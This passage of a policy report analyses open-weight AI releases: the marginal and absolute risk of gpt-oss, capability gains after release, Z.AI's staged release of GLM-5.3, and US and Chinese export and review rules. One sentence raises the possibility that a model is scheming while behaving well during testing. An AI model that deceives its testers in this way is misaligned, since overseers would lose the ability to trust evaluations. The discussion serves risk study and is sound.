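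OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI published the weights.

This was a serious test by the standards of open releases, although OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to publish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because they gave the competing open models no extra training. They also acknowledge that gpt-oss might have proved more dangerous with better supporting software or further training on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

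OpenAI's researchers also did not test gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third kind of risk the company tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous in that respect. This was reasonable in 2025, but a test of a transformatively powerful AI would have to include it.

The margin of safety was also thin. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Zhang points out that gpt-oss-120b trailed OpenAI's best closed model by only 1.2 percentage points on one test of practical biological knowledge. People could infer little about the following spring's open models from the fact that gpt-oss-120b was just below the threshold in August.

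### Marginal risk

The comparison with other open models estimated marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. This is the right quantity for judging the effect of a single release. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost no one and deprives everyone of its benefits.

Small increases accumulate. A rule might allow a new open model to score at most two points above the best existing one on Epoch AI's index. If every developer followed it, four releases that each gained the full two points would still raise the level of open models by eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high or critical level without any single large step, and they advise developers to consider absolute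 risk too.

Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can also leave the total risk uncounted. If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds almost no danger because the other will publish anyway, even though the two releases together add all of it.

An absolute ceiling would solve both problems, since no developer could publish a model above it, whatever others had released. But if only one developer observes the ceiling, it loses customers and gains little safety once a rival has released a model above the ceiling, so a ceiling works best if all developers follow it. Tse and colleagues suggest a weaker measure, in which each developer regularly checks whether the accumulated progress of open models should change its threshold.

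The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline. A closed model that refuses most dangerous requests and bans users who keep making them gives attackers less help than its test scores suggest. Comparing an open model with a closed model's full abilities therefore makes the release look safer than it is, unless attackers can easily get around the closed model's protections. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

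### Abilities that emerge after release

A pre-release test measures only what people can get out of the model with the methods available at the time. For example, the cheap reasoning training of early 2025 came too late for Llama 3 405B's pre-release tests, but people could still apply it to the published weights.

A developer should therefore leave a margin between a model's worst-case score and the ceiling, to allow for improvements after release. Suppose the score is ten points below the ceiling and new methods add six points a year to what people can get out of the same weights. The model would pass the ceiling after 20 months, with no new release for anyone to review. Nobody can predict that rate well, and the gains may come in jumps.

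New methods are better at drawing out skills a model partly has than at supplying facts it never learned, which is one reason to filter dangerous material from the training data. Old weights also matter less once a stronger open model is available. The danger is greatest from the strongest open model when a new method appears. Its developer could at least test the model again and warn the people who would have to defend against it.

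### Staged release and delay

A developer can open access in steps instead of publishing a model on the day it is ready. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave other users access through its service, and released the weights last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.AI published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and eventually released it under the permissive MIT licence.

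During those two weeks Z.AI could still monitor users, repair faults and cancel the release if the partners found something alarming. The period also gave defenders a little time. In the earlier example of a million vulnerable computers, about 750,000 would still be exposed two weeks after a patch came out, and 325,000 after two months. Two weeks is long enough to find and repair some serious flaws in popular software, but too short for most organisations to install the repairs.

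Waiting has value even apart from patches, because a developer can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. Suppose an open release would bring one unit of benefit a year for five years, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would do 200 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 5 − 0.05 × 200 = −5. If six more months of testing would catch four in five such flaws, the developer would have a 96 per cent chance of publishing, with a benefit of 4.5 units, and a 1 per cent chance of releasing a flawed model. The expected value of waiting is then 0.96 × 4.5 − 0.01 × 200 ≈ 2.3, which is also better than the zero from never publishing. With these invented figures, waiting is better than publishing now whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 0.3 per cent.

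The value of delaying a release to test the model depends on whether the tests can find the flaw. Tests can often detect dangerous knowledge of biology. But six months of good behaviour might be very little evidence that a model isn't scheming, so waiting would help mainly by giving researchers time to invent better tests.

How a developer stages access affects the risk of leaks. If it sends copies of the weights to 50 partners and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, there is a 39 per cent chance that the weights become public early. Letting partners use the model on the developer's machines avoids most of this risk but makes some research on the model's internals harder.

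### The case for openness

The best arguments for publishing weights concern research, defence and the distribution of power. All three apply to safety as well as to commerce.

An independent team with the weights can check a developer's claims and discover that a model is biased or unsafe without needing the developer's permission. Defenders can keep using an open model if a supplier withdraws service. Tse and colleagues also expect open models to reduce the control that a few rich companies and countries have over AI, and to give people elsewhere some influence over its development. Casper and colleagues share part of this concern, writing that some systems might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

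These benefits are real but hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so it relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national output worldwide in the long run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the benefits may outweigh the added risk, and this seems likely for most of today's models.

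For a transformatively powerful model, each argument for releasing the weights has to justify giving them to everybody immediately. The research argument mostly doesn't, because a few hundred vetted teams could do much of the work under supervision, and a public release a year later would let others join them. The defence argument is stronger because some defenders can't wait for vetting, but verified access can still serve many of the most important defenders.

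Vetted access does not distribute power, because whoever grants the access can withdraw it. If a handful of companies had the only transformatively powerful AIs, they might gain more influence than any democratic government could check. This is the most serious reason to publish such a model despite the danger. But weights provide limited power without hardware, so publication would help a medium-sized country far more than a village, and it would also help the few companies that own most of the hardware. Governments could also try to limit concentrated power by requiring laboratories to serve customers on equal terms, or by sharing control of a model among several countries. Such methods are untested at this scale, and someone who distrusts them can reasonably prefer open weights.

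### The dispute in the United States

In July 2026, within days of Kimi K3's launch, the Trump administration was again considering a ban on leading Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, though such a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights.

The industry letter against prohibition followed on 24 July. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* lists Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir among the letter's backers and reports that nearly 200 start-ups also objected to broad restrictions, which they feared would raise their costs and strengthen larger suppliers. Three days later, Amodei said Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban and preferred targeted controls based on what a model can do and how likely people are to misuse it. He has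 also called for compulsory government safety reviews of open and closed models.

The two sides were closer than the headlines suggested, but their commercial interests still differ. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if its open competitors faced more rules.

*Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) separates two problems that can be confused: the danger to American security if China develops powerful AI, and the danger that anyone in the world can obtain a powerful hacking tool. Banning Chinese models in the United States might address some of the first problem, such as American companies' dependence on a rival's technology. It would do almost nothing about the second, because a criminal in another country could still use the same weights against American targets.

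#### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Companies can submit a model before release, and the government has up to 30 days to assess it, according to Key4biz's *AI, la Casa Bianca sceglie una linea selettiva*. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency, help decide which models are capable enough to need review.

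At a private meeting on 4 August, officials reportedly told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the US frontier model review. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports this for American models, and The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports it for Chinese ones. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so these accounts rely on unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, adds that the government might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply.

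The exemption is backwards for safety, because a review before release is most valuable when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The practical excuse for exempting Chinese models is that Moonshot would be very unlikely to give an unreleased model to the American government, but this does not apply to American developers. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross offered a broader defence, that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date almost immediately. But the review is voluntary and lasts at most a month, which is a short delay for a developer that has spent many months training a model.

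#### Export controls

Export controls restrict transfers to particular countries, so they fit badly with files that anyone can download. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have been the first American export control on model weights, but it exempted weights that were already public, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The rule's strict conditions on where companies could store powerful models would therefore have applied only to closed ones. It never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

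Chip controls affect open models indirectly, by making them harder to train. In November 2026 the United States announced that data centres would need a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. This closes a route many Chinese developers had used to access chips they could not import. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes a Shanghai investor, Bob Chen, who called the combined American measures a "total lockdown" in the short term. If he is right, open models may fall further behind closed ones, giving defenders more time to prepare. But the measures may also speed up China's switch to its own chips, which the United States would find harder to control.

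#### The First Amendment

A U.S. law requiring permission to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects publication and courts are especially hostile to rules that block it in advance.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting it online counted as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that the source code was protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. That decision was withdrawn so the case could be reheard, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 another appeal court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what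 the code does.

Weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but no one can read trillions of numbers that way. A court could therefore treat the file more as a machine than as a message. However, researchers publish weights to share their work, and other researchers do learn from studying them. No court appears to have decided the question.

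A narrow law would have the best chance of surviving a legal challenge. It might apply only to models that had shown a specific and severe danger in tests, set a short deadline for the government's decision and allow a quick appeal. A licence requirement for all large models would be much easier to challenge. The voluntary review avoids this legal problem, but it can't stop a developer that chooses to publish the weights.

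### China's draft rules

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so the Chinese government's decisions may matter more than the US government's. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others to discuss export controls on both open and closed models, according to FDD (2026), an American research institute. On 16 October two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI.

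The draft includes an outright ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. For the most advanced general models, it would require a licence to export the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three tests, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
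- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The size test is a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3, which led the open models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, has fewer than two trillion parameters. A developer could also design a model to stay just under the limit. The ranking test would catch more of the models that matter, but rankings disagree, and the draft doesn't say which ones to use.

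It is also unclear how much the rule would restrict open releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government promises simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk observes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is over the size limit, during the consultation, though its reasons are not known. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the restrictions would not cover access through websites and online services. A company could therefore avoid some of the new rules by keeping a model closed and selling it as a service.

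Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson describe this decision, along with Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions in their models' hacking ability, as responses to government signals. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company earns more from a leading model when customers can't run it themselves. Either way, developers had begun to change what they published while the rules were still a draft.

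The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but ChinaTalk reads many of the controls as mainly protecting intellectual property. The way officials grant licences would show which aim matters more to them. A government worried about safety would refuse to let anyone publish a dangerous model, while one worried about losing an advantage would object only to foreigners getting it, which is hard to prevent once the weights are online.

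### Whether one refusal changes the outcome

Critics of restriction argue that it is pointless for one company to hold back if another will publish. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another would consider that model too dangerous to open.

Refusing to release a model's weights achieves less when more developers could publish an equivalent model. Suppose five developers could each publish an equally dangerous model, and each would do so independently at an unpredictable time, after a year on average. The first release would then come after an average of 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. If one developer refused, the average would rise to three months, a gain of less than three weeks. If four refused, it would rise to a year. When a developer far ahead of everyone else refuses, it delays publication by its whole lead. Closed laboratories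 already give defenders four to six months this way whenever they keep a new model's weights private.

Leaks and theft shorten the delay but do not make it worthless. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody stole and published the weights, the weights would still have a 59 per cent chance of staying private for five years. A thief who wants an advantage over others also has a reason not to publish.

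The same reasoning applies to countries. If only the United States restricted open weights, people everywhere could still download Kimi and GLM. The best open models would probably be less capable for a while if only China restricted them, but Mistral in France and several American companies also publish open models. A joint restriction would achieve much more. It might need only a few signatories at first, because few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and monitoring large computing clusters could help show whether those organisations were complying.

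The number of developers able to build such a model will grow as training becomes cheaper. Even by the lowest estimates, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by more than half each year, so a model that five developers can build today may be within reach of dozens a few years later. An agreement among a few governments can therefore delay the publication of a dangerous model but probably cannot prevent it permanently. The delay is useful only if someone uses it to replace the hospital computers that no longer receive updates and to persuade the DNA suppliers that don't yet screen their orders to start.
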